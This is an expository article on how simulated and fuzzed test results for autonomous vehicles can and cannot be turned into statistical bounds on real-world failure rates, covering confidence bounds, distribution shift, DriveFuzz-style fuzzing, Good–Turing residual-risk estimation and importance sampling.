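# Translating simulated test results into statistical claims about real-world autonomous vehicle failure rates

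## From a simulated failure count to a claim about the road

An autonomous vehicle's software interprets data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), predicts how other road users will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. Developers test this software on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation, where each mile costs least. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in February 2026 that its vehicles had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions of miles in simulation.

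Simulated testing produces two numbers, the scenarios run and the failures among them. Regulators and passengers want to know how often the vehicle will fail in real traffic. The simulated results can support an estimate of that rate, but only under conditions that have little to do with how many simulations a developer can run.

### What a simulated test measures

A simulated test replaces the world around the driving software with a computer model. The simulator works out where every road user is, generates the sensor readings the vehicle would receive, and passes them to the software. The software returns steering and braking commands, the simulator advances the scene by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats. Simpler simulators give the software a list of nearby objects instead of sensor readings. Waymo's simulator generates camera and lidar data, and its engineers can change the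 weather, the time of day, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users.

When the run ends, a script checks whether the vehicle passed. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, built such scripts for CARLA, an open-source simulator. The simulator writes specified values to a log file, and the script compares them with scoring rules.

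A scenario is a short episode of traffic, including a stretch of road, its conditions, the road users present and their movements over time. Myers and Saigol distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the traffic in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario gives a range for each variable, such as the other car's speed or the gap it leaves. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator. "Scenario type" below means a group of concrete scenarios that share a description.

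The analyst also has to choose what counts as a failure. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) say a failure can be a crash, a death, a near-miss or a human taking over the controls. These events differ in frequency by orders of magnitude, so a failure rate means little unless the analyst states which event it counts.

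### Failure rates per scenario and per mile

An autonomous vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to drive itself. Within that domain, some scenarios occur every few minutes and others once in millions of miles. The operational distribution P describes these frequencies. P(x) is the probability that a scenario picked at random from real driving is x.

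Let I(x) equal 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario x and 0 if it passes. The failure rate per scenario, θ, is the average of this pass/fail indicator over the operational distribution:

θ = Σ P(x) · I(x)

Zhao and colleagues write the sum as an integral because speeds and distances vary continuously. In both forms, θ is the share of scenarios that end in failure when each scenario occurs as often as it does on the road.

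A rate per mile requires one more quantity, the exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets each type of scenario. If a vehicle meets type i on average eᵢ times per mile and fails in a proportion θᵢ of those encounters, then:

failures per mile = Σ eᵢ · θᵢ

A hypothetical vehicle can fail in only two ways. Another car cuts in front of it once every 5 miles, and the vehicle fails in one of every 10 million cut-ins. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 2,000 miles, and the vehicle fails in one of every 50,000 such encounters. Cut-ins contribute 0.2 × 0.0000001 failures per mile, or 2 per 100 million miles. Hidden pedestrians contribute 0.0005 × 0.00002 failures per mile, or 1 per 100 million miles. Hidden pedestrians are 400 times rarer than cut-ins but account for a third of all failures.

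In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) take exposure from recorded road driving and crash probability from simulation, then multiply the two by crash severity to obtain a risk. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure by searching driving data for each scenario category and counting the encounters per hour. Myers and Saigol work in the opposite direction, dividing the hourly rate of harm that a regulator will tolerate by the number of encounters per hour to get the largest share of tests that may end in that harm. Testers can run as many tests of each type as they like, but the concrete scenarios within a type must follow real-world frequencies, or θᵢ will be wrong.

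If all scenarios are clips of equal length and together form a fair sample of driving, the failure rate per mile is the number of failures divided by the total distance driven. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) reports a simulated test of openpilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, and counts a run as a failure if the vehicle comes within 0.1 seconds of a collision. About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run lasted 10 seconds at roughly 20 metres per second, so 10,000 runs cover 2,000 kilometres, and the rate is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

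### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers draw n scenarios independently from P and the vehicle passes all of them. The failure rate may still be above zero, since the failing scenarios may simply not have come up. If the true rate is θ, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of θ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

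(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n for any large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, the procedure will give a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular vehicle's failure rate is below the bound.

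For 10,000 clean scenarios, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 scenarios. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.00047. Myers and Saigol consider a stricter target, a severe outcome in no more than one test in 10 million. Ten million clean runs are not enough to show that a vehicle meets it, because a vehicle that fails at exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of completing them all without a severe outcome. The rule of three requires 30 million clean runs.

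The best-known use of the formula is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The report estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the vehicles would have to drive without a death to give 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

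That is the most favourable case. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles. To show that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, it would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Testing against the human rates of more frequent events takes far less driving. It would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury for the injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash for the crash rate.

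Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and named virtual testing and simulation among the alternatives. A decade later, *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes scenario-based assessment as the dominant response to their result. Simulation is attractive because simulated crashes hurt nobody, thousands of simulations can run at once, and testers can skip the empty roads on which a mature system almost never fails. If simulated miles counted as road miles, a billion failure-free miles would put an upper bound of 0.3 per 100 million miles on the failure rate, less than a third of the human fatality rate.

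A scenario without a failure is much weaker evidence of a low per-mile failure rate than a mile without one. If the 10,000 scenarios above were like the clips in the openpilot test, they would cover about 1,250 miles in total, and the bound would be one failure per 415 miles. By comparison, American drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles.

### Three sources of error

Testers who choose their scenarios draw from a test distribution, written Q, instead of P. Q describes how often each scenario enters the test set. Fuzzing is an extreme case, in which software automatically alters existing scenarios and usually steers the alterations towards failure. The share of failures in a test set drawn from Q estimates Σ Q(x) · I(x), the failure rate if scenarios occurred on the road as often as they do in the test set.

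*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a method that certifies a vehicle that passes all n sampled cases as avoiding collision in a stated proportion of situations, with confidence that grows with n. The method fits a naturalistic distribution to human driving data but samples the test cases from another distribution that spreads them across levels of risk. A clean record therefore supports a claim about a proportion of that test space and doesn't give a collision rate per mile.

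The gap between a simulated failure share and the true failure rate on the road has three parts:

- Sampling error is the difference between the share of failures observed and the share that an endless run of the same test would produce.
- Distribution error is the difference between the simulated failure rate under Q and the simulated failure rate under P.
- The reality gap is the difference between the simulated failure rate under P and the real one.

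An invented example with two scenario types gives a sense of their sizes.

| Scenario type | Share of real driving (P) | Share of test set (Q) | Failure probability in simulation | Failure probability on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in dry weather | 99% | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Cut-in on a wet road | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.0004 per scenario. The test set, half of which consists of wet cut-ins, has an expected failure share of 0.00505, nearly 13 times the true rate. With 10,000 runs, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.0007. A million runs would reduce it to 0.00007, but the estimate would still be close to 0.00505. Multiplying each result by its importance weight, the ratio P/Q, removes the distribution error and lowers the estimate to 0.0002. This is half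 the true rate because the simulator makes wet roads too easy, and more runs would not correct that error.

When Zhao and colleagues compare a simulated estimate with one from the road, they similarly separate sampling error in the simulator, sampling error on the road, and a bias that only a better simulator can reduce. They include no term for distribution error because the simulated and road scenarios match. In their example, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but these results give 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and the simulator meets the requirement only after its developers improve it.

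They then scale up to 50,000 runs and obtain a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. The road estimate of 3.4% lies outside this interval, but the two results are compatible because 500 road scenarios leave a wide margin (roughly 1.8% to 5.0%). The narrow interval applies only to the failure rate inside the simulator, and treating it as the margin on the road estimate would greatly overstate that estimate's precision. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will appear to agree with it.

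### What a full translation assumes

Bounding the road failure rate from a simulated failure count requires six assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold: the operational distribution is known, the test set reaches every kind of failure, the draws are independent, the simulator is faithful, the failure detector is correct, and the software and conditions stay the same.

Analysts infer P from limited recordings, so nobody knows it exactly, and it changes as cities build roads and dig them up. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how far a test set departs from road conditions. Their example sorts driving into 32 categories by weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, and reports the distance between the test and road distributions as an interval because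 the road distribution is uncertain. One of their measures, total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any group of categories. Even at a distance of 0.05, if the vehicle's failures fall in the group that the test set underrepresents, the road failure rate could exceed the tested one by as much as 0.05, which would make a sampling bound of 0.0003 irrelevant.

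The test set must also include every kind of scenario in which the vehicle can fail. If a kind is missing, its failures are left out of the count, though they may add a great deal to the rate on the road. For example, a scenario that occurs once in 10 million miles and kills someone half the time adds 5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. Reweighting cannot correct for a missing scenario, because there are no results to reweight. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite, so testers can argue that their set is complete but cannot check this by listing them all. Coverage scores measure which parts of the scenario space the tests have visited, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this does not translate into an estimate of the remaining risk.

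The bound assumes that scenarios are independent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states the usual model for road miles, in which the failure probability per mile is constant and events in one mile are independent of events in any other. The equivalent assumption for simulation is harder to justify when scenarios are altered versions of the same drives. If a developer makes 100 variants of each of 100 recorded drives, and all variants of a drive pass or fail together, 10,000 results without a failure provide only as much evidence as 100 independent results. The bound is then about 0.03 instead of 0.0003.

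A faithful simulator needs accurate models of sensors, vehicle dynamics, weather and other road users. Op den Camp and de Gelder want documented validation for each model. Repeating simulated scenarios in physical tests can measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality. The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because a simulated crash that would never happen on the road wastes engineering time, while a hazard missing from the simulator produces a false pass.

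The script that scores the runs also makes errors. If it misses half of all failures, 10,000 runs with no recorded failures give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the rate of detected failures, but 0.0006 on the rate of all failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a subtler problem, where the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind. They consider a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or fail to brake, and find that data without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Their analysis assumes the labels are correct, which they acknowledge is hard to guarantee. For example, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

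Finally, a bound applies only to one version of the software in one set of conditions. Developers update the software often, and a new city or season changes P. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence from one season counts in another when the vehicle stays the same. They assume an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and take the worst case among all the prior beliefs compatible with that judgement and their other constraints. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for future work.

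## What a failure count on a fuzzed test set can prove

Security engineers use fuzzers to find faults in ordinary software, and a driving fuzzer applies the same method to traffic scenarios. A good one produces far more dangerous traffic than a vehicle would meet on the road. Its failure count does not meet two assumptions behind a bound on the road failure rate, because the scenarios do not follow the operational distribution P and each one depends on earlier results.

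### How a driving fuzzer works

In *DriveFuzz*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a fuzzer that runs on the CARLA simulator. They used it to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and Behavior Agent, the driving software that comes with CARLA. A failure in their experiments is a collision, a traffic violation such as speeding or leaving the lane, or standing still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.

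The fuzzer starts from a seed scenario, which consists of a map, a starting point and a destination, in sunny weather and with no other road users. Kim and colleagues made 40 seeds, eight for each of five settings (urban streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts), and kept only those that the vehicle could complete without trouble. From each seed, the fuzzer repeats a cycle of four steps:

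1. It adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle, then produces a batch of variants by changing details such as positions, speeds or the weather.
2. It simulates each variant. If the vehicle fails, the fuzzer saves the scenario and moves on to another seed.
3. If the vehicle passes, the fuzzer scores how well it drove. The score is −(a + b + t + o + u + c/d), where the first five letters count hard accelerations, hard brakings, hard turns, oversteers and understeers, d is the smallest distance to another road user, and c is a constant.
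4. It selects the variant with the lowest score as the starting point for the next cycle, which adds another road user or puddle.

The fuzzer abandons a seed after a set number of cycles without a failure. In a week, it exposed 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA. In one of the CARLA bugs, Autoware kept steering further left to stay on its path, but the simulator did not turn the car properly and the car hit a building. It would be wrong to count that crash as an Autoware failure.

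The cycle doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs on the road. Roundabouts supply a fifth of the seeds because they are one of the five settings Kim and colleagues chose. The selection step also makes the draws dependent. If the worst-scoring variant has a pedestrian close to the bumper, every variant in the next batch contains that pedestrian too. Stopping at the first failure further distorts the count, because each pass through a seed contributes at most one failure, however many similar scenarios would have failed.

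As a result, the count depends on the search method as well as on the vehicle. Kim and colleagues ran the fuzzer on Autoware for six hours from a single seed, three times with the driving score and three times without it. It found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without, although Autoware itself was unchanged. The 19 failures came from three bugs. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a method that predicts near-misses during a simulation and then fuzzes the scenarios around them. This method exposed 129% more failures than a random search.

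### From the test set to the road

Even if the tests are drawn independently, the failure count is weak evidence of the failure rate on real roads. For example, a developer might run 10,000 tests in a toy domain with two groups of scenarios.

| Scenario group | Share of driving (P) | Share of test set (Q) | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 10% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 90% | 9,000 | 90 |

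The raw failure rate is 90 in 10,000, or 0.9%. The analyst can calculate an upper limit on the underlying rate using the exact binomial bound, which extends the zero-failure formula to any number of failures. If the tests are independent, the 95% upper bound is about 1.07%.

That figure is an upper bound on the failure rate under Q. If the test set is a fixed list instead of a random sample and the developer runs all of it, the developer knows that exactly 0.9% of the list fails. Neither calculation uses P.

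Hoeffding's inequality is a more general bound. It applies to any independent results between 0 and 1, including graded ones such as a severity score. The probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), so the 95% margin is:

t = √(ln 20 / 2n) ≈ 0.012 for n = 10,000

This raises the ceiling to about 2.1%, which still applies only to Q. The margin doesn't shrink when failures are rare, so with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality would still give a ceiling of 1.2%, while the rule of three would give 0.03%. The developer would need about 1.5 trillion tests to reduce the margin to one in a million.

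A version of the inequality holds even for a fuzzer that adapts during its search. The same margin then applies to the failure probability averaged over all steps of the search. That average is specific to one campaign, meaning one complete run of the fuzzer, and would change if the developer ran another.

To reach P, the analyst needs a bound on the effect of the changed frequencies. One option is the total variation distance, which limits how far the failure rates under P and Q can differ:

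θ_P ≤ θ_Q + TV(P, Q)

In the toy domain, the distance is the difference between the two shares of hard scenarios, 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899. Adding it to 1.07% gives a ceiling of about 91%, which is too high to be useful. The method could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 scenarios only if P and Q agreed to within 0.0001 on every group of scenarios, and a fuzzed test set would not match real driving that closely.

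The largest importance weight gives a better result. An ordinary scenario has a weight of 0.999/0.1, or about 10, and a hard one has a weight of 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001. No failure can count for more than the largest weight, so:

θ_P ≤ w_max · θ_Q ≈ 10 × 1.07% ≈ 11%

This ceiling is high because the calculation ignores which group the failures came from. If all 90 had occurred in ordinary scenarios, the vehicle would have failed in 9% of them, and its estimated road failure rate would be 9%. If all 90 had occurred in hard scenarios, weighting each group by P/Q would give an estimate of 0.001%. The same total on the same test set can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 9,000.

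The largest weight must also be finite, but the weight is infinite for any road scenario the fuzzer can never generate. DriveFuzz (Kim et al.) limits the speed of other road users, for example to 20 miles per hour for vehicles, to prevent unrealistic movements. With that limit, the test set contains no traffic moving at 40 miles per hour, so its results put no bound on failures in such traffic.

A developer may reply that the test set is harder than the road and the raw rate of 0.9% must therefore be an overestimate. The difference between the two rates has an exact formula:

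θ_P − θ_Q = Cov_Q(w, I)

The right-hand side is the covariance, over the test distribution, between a scenario's importance weight and the pass/fail indicator. It is negative when failures concentrate in scenarios that the test set overrepresents, in which case the raw rate is an overestimate. It is positive when the vehicle fails mostly in scenarios that testers consider easy. Kim and colleagues found faults of this kind in Autoware, which failed to label traffic lights and stop signs correctly regardless of location or weather. Testing such a vehicle in more dangerous traffic would not make the raw rate a safe upper bound on the real-world failure rate.

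### Estimating what the fuzzer has yet to find

The failures a fuzzer has found also give some information about those it has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a problem in ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest sorts them into species and uses the rare species to estimate how many are missing from the sample. In this analogy, each test run is a specimen and the behaviour it reveals is its species.

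Let f₁ be the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once in n runs. The Good–Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next run reveals a new behaviour at:

U = f₁ / n

The reasoning is that any of the n runs could have come last. A fraction f₁/n of them were the only runs of their kind, and each of these would have revealed a new kind if it had come last.

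Suppose the 90 failures in the toy domain fall into 12 kinds, of which four occurred once and two occurred twice. The estimated probability that the next run reveals a new kind of failure is 4/10,000, or one in 2,500. A related formula estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), or four, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. From these numbers, Böhme's extrapolation formula predicts that another 10,000 runs would lower the chance of finding a new kind on the next run to about one in 6,800. A developer can use this prediction to decide whether to keep fuzzing.

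When the fuzzer has found no failures, the estimate can also serve as an upper bound on the probability of a failure. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that the first failure would itself be a new behaviour, so its probability cannot exceed that of discovering anything new. He limits the claim to failures that the fuzzer can generate and the detector can recognise. DriveFuzz adds vehicles, pedestrians and puddles but no animals, so its results could not be used to estimate how often a vehicle will hit a deer.

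Böhme developed the method for security, where the fuzzer's own distribution is relevant because an attacker may well run a similar fuzzer. The chance that the fuzzer finds something new then approximates the attacker's chance of doing so. Road scenarios come from P, not from a search for the vehicle's weaknesses, so a one-in-2,500 chance of a new failure under Q could correspond to a far larger or far smaller chance on the road.

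The estimator also assumes that the runs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Böhme notes that this holds for fuzzers that ignore the results of earlier runs, but a fuzzer like DriveFuzz uses those results to choose what to try next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting estimation error adaptive bias. The probability of finding a given error rises during the campaign, so an estimate that weights early and late runs equally can be lower than the current chance of a discovery. The paper proposes two new classes of estimators to deal with this.

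The size of the error varies in practice. In *STADS*, Böhme tested the original estimator on six programs for a total of 8.2 months with AFL, a widely used adaptive fuzzer. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme found that the Good–Turing estimate was too high, which is an error on the cautious side. A tester who waited for it to fall below a chosen threshold would spend seven times longer than one who used their new estimator. One input can reveal several new behaviours at once, and the older method counts them as separate discoveries.

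It is unclear how well these results carry over to driving. Ordinary programs run quickly, and Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day. DriveFuzz, by contrast, averaged 150 seconds per scenario. Driving also has no natural equivalent of a species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to the conditions in which a machine-learning system will operate, treats defining those conditions as a central step. If testers sort scenarios only by weather and road type, they will soon see every category several times and the estimate will fall to zero, but if they also record exact speeds and distances, almost every scenario will be unique and the estimate will be close to 1.

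Another problem is that testers often decide when to stop by looking at the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound, valid no matter when they stop, on the probability of an unseen kind of failure. The bound still requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it would apply to real-world driving only if the scenarios came from P.

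### Scenario coverage and very small test sets

Many developers judge a test set by its coverage, the share of predefined categories that contain at least one test. Zhao and colleagues object that the categories are partly arbitrary, because testers must decide where to divide continuous variables such as speed. The number of categories also grows quickly, with ten variables of five values each producing 9.8 million combinations.

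Full coverage is weak evidence even within a single category. If the vehicle passes one randomly chosen scenario in a category, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate there is 95%. Lowering the bound to 0.03% takes 10,000 tests without a failure in that category. A scheme with 32 categories would need 320,000 such tests, compared with 32 for full coverage.

Code coverage, a common measure for other software, is even less informative for driving systems, because a new scenario can cause a crash without running any new code. Kim and colleagues found that coverage soon levels off in these systems, which run the same loops repeatedly while the traffic around the vehicle changes.

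Coverage can help bound the failure rate if the analyst knows how often each category occurs. If untested categories make up 0.5% of real driving, they can add at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. The tested categories still need their own bounds, and 0.5 points is far too loose a bound for an event as rare as a serious crash.

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of tests much further, estimating a crash rate from 5, 10 or 20 scenarios in which another car cuts in ahead. Each scenario is a combination of the distance between the cars and how fast that distance is changing. Recordings of human drivers supply the frequency of each combination, so P is known for this scenario type.

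Li and colleagues start with four surrogate models, simple mathematical drivers that represent the kinds of vehicle under test. These models take little computing power to run, so the team can calculate how each would perform across the whole range of cut-ins. They then search for a small set of weighted scenarios that reproduces the models' known crash rates as closely as possible. To assess a new vehicle, a tester runs those scenarios and adds up the weighted results.

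The method has a guaranteed maximum error only for a vehicle whose crash probability in every scenario is a weighted average of the four models' crash probabilities. For one set of ten scenarios, the guaranteed maximum was 0.000149. Li and colleagues tested this limit on 1,000 artificial vehicles that met the condition, with crash rates between 0.00046 and 0.0049, and every estimate was within it.

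Li and colleagues also tested three vehicles that were not built as averages of the four models. With ten scenarios, the average errors for the first two were 0.00061 and 0.00038, or 20% and 27% of their true crash rates. These errors are about 4 and 2.5 times the guaranteed maximum, although they had optimised the scenarios for these tests with slightly different settings. The results are still much better than random sampling from P, which usually produces no crashes in ten scenarios and therefore an estimate of zero.

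Ten pass/fail results are too few to measure a crash rate of one in 1,000. Most of the precision comes from assuming that the new vehicle resembles the surrogate models. Li and colleagues show that when it does not, the error limit needs two extra terms, one of which is the difference in crash rate between the real vehicle and the nearest average of the models. Optimising the scenarios cannot reduce that term. In one of the Autoware bugs in *DriveFuzz*, the software detected a vehicle cutting in but did not brake for it. Surrogate models that always react to the car ahead would not reveal this fault.

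### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two purposes of testing. Debug testing, which includes fuzzing, looks for faults so that engineers can fix them, and it usually ignores how often each scenario occurs. Acceptance testing measures how reliable the finished system is, which requires either drawing scenarios from P or correcting the results for the difference between P and the distribution used.

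A fuzzer that finds many faults may still improve safety less than ordinary random testing. To compare the two approaches, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model that Frankl and colleagues published for conventional software in 1998. In their model, the vehicle has a single fault that causes a failure in a proportion q of real-world scenarios. If testing triggers the fault, engineers remove it completely and the failure rate drops to zero; otherwise it stays at q.

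With t scenarios drawn at random from P, the probability of missing the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ. The expected failure rate after testing and repair is therefore:

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In scenario-based testing, the developer instead runs tᵢ tests of each scenario type i, and each has a probability dᵢ of triggering the fault. The expected failure rate becomes:

q ∏(1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ)

If the chance of triggering the fault is the same for every type, scenario-based testing is better whenever that chance is higher than q. A fuzzer is meant to raise the chance above q by steering tests towards failures. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can get stuck around one kind of failure and miss others, for which dᵢ may be close to zero.

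When the fault affects only one scenario type, whether testing every type equally works better than random testing depends on how common that type is. Suppose q is one in 10,000 and the developer has 10,000 tests. Random testing has a 37% chance of missing the fault. Now suppose the developer instead runs 100 tests of each of 100 types, drawing the scenarios within each type at their natural frequencies. If the faulty type makes up 0.1% of driving, one in ten of its scenarios triggers the fault, and the chance of missing it is about 0.003%. If the type makes up 20% of driving, only one in 2,000 of its scenarios triggers the fault, and the chance of missing it is 95%. The two approaches are about equally likely to miss the fault when the type makes up 1% of driving, the same as its share of the tests.

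These formulas can compare testing strategies but can't measure a particular vehicle, because q and dᵢ are unknown in practice. They also show why the number of faults found is a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 1,000 of them would prevent only as many failures as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A fuzzer could find many such bugs and still miss the few that cause most failures on the road.

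Rare faults matter more in driving than this comparison suggests, because a failure can kill. A car that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 1.1 billion miles in 5,000 years. If each failure caused one death, a dozen bugs that each caused one failure every 5,000 years would match human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Developers therefore have good reason to fix the rare faults that fuzzers find, but they cannot tell from the number of fixes how much risk remains.

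### Rerunning a test set after a fix

Suppose the developer of the toy vehicle fixes all 90 failures, reruns the same 10,000 scenarios and sees no failures. The rule of three doesn't give a valid bound from this result, even under Q, because the developer changed the software in response to those scenarios.

In the model above, a repair removes the whole fault and introduces no new one. Real repairs may be narrower. If the engineers' changes correct the 90 recorded scenarios but only half of the similar ones, the failure rate in hard scenarios falls from 1% to 0.5%. The rerun would then produce no failures, but a fresh set of the same size and composition would produce about 45.

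Random variation in the simulator can make the software seem improved even when nothing has been repaired. The CARLA bugs that Kim and colleagues found include occasional inconsistent results. If each of the 90 failed scenarios has a 10% chance of failing on any run, about 81 of them will pass when the developer reruns them with unchanged software. Some of the scenarios that passed the first time would now fail, but the developer would have to rerun those too to find out.

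A fresh test set drawn after the repair avoids both problems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* tests the vehicle in dynamic traffic instead of a fixed series of scenarios, partly to make it harder for a developer to prepare for particular situations. The vehicle drives laps of a route at Mcity, a test facility in Michigan.

Fresh tests can still mislead if the developer repeats them until one succeeds. A vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the 95% bound has a 5% chance of completing a test set without a failure. If a developer tests 20 successive versions with that failure rate, each on a new set, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An assessor who sees only the successful test can't correct for this, so the developer has to report every attempt.

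## Importance weighting: turning failures on a skewed test set into a rate

An analyst can still estimate the road failure rate from a skewed test set if they know how heavily it overrepresents each scenario. Importance sampling multiplies each failure by its importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the scenario's probability on the road and Q(x) is its probability in the test set. A failure in a scenario that the testers drew 900 times too often counts as 1/900 of a failure. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, lists insurance company collapses and electrical blackouts among the rare events that call for the method.

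### The weighted estimate

Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate θ = Σ P(x) · I(x) by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

θ = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · I(x) = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · I(x)

The right-hand side is the average of w(x) · I(x) over scenarios drawn from Q. A tester who draws n scenarios from Q can therefore estimate θ by averaging the weighted results:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ)

Each term in this average has an expected value of θ, so the average does too. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the whole test.

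The proof divides by Q(x), so Q(x) must be positive wherever P(x) · I(x) is, meaning wherever a failure can occur in real driving. Q can be zero for scenarios that the vehicle always passes, because they add nothing to the sum. If Q is zero for some failures, the estimate converges to θ minus the probability of those failures in real driving. Testers rarely know in advance where the failures are, and Owen's safe choice is a Q that is positive wherever P is.

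The tester must also be able to calculate Q(x). A fuzzer such as DriveFuzz arrives at a scenario through a long search, and nobody can calculate the probability that the search would end there, so its failures can't be weighted directly. A developer can instead use them to design a test distribution, fix that distribution, and draw a fresh test set from it.

### The ideal test distribution

The choice of Q doesn't affect the expected value of the estimate, but it has a large effect on the variance:

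Var(θ̂) = (1/n) · [Σ P(x)² · I(x) / Q(x) − θ²]

Only failing scenarios contribute to the sum. A term is large when its scenario is fairly common on the road but rarely sampled from Q.

The ideal test distribution is Q(x) = P(x) · I(x)/θ, which is P restricted to failures and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each term of the sum then equals P(x) · I(x) · θ, the terms add up to θ², and the variance is zero. Every test drawn from this distribution would end in a failure with a weight of θ, so a single test would be enough to find θ. Building the distribution requires a complete list of the failures and the value of θ, which is what the tester is trying to find. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) treats it as a benchmark that a good test distribution should resemble.

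Owen calculates that when scenarios are drawn directly from P, the real-world distribution, estimating a failure rate θ with a standard error of 10% of θ takes about 100/θ tests. That is 10 million tests for a failure rate of one in 100,000.

### What the standard error leaves out

In the toy domain, the vehicle failed in 90 of 9,000 hard tests, each with a weight of about 0.0011, and in none of 1,000 ordinary ones. The weighted estimate is:

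θ̂ = 90 × 0.0011 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00001

This calculation assumes that scenarios within each group follow their real-world frequencies. The standard error is about 0.000001, so the 95% interval (two standard errors either way) runs from 0.000008 to 0.000012. Reaching the same precision by drawing from P would take about 9 million tests.

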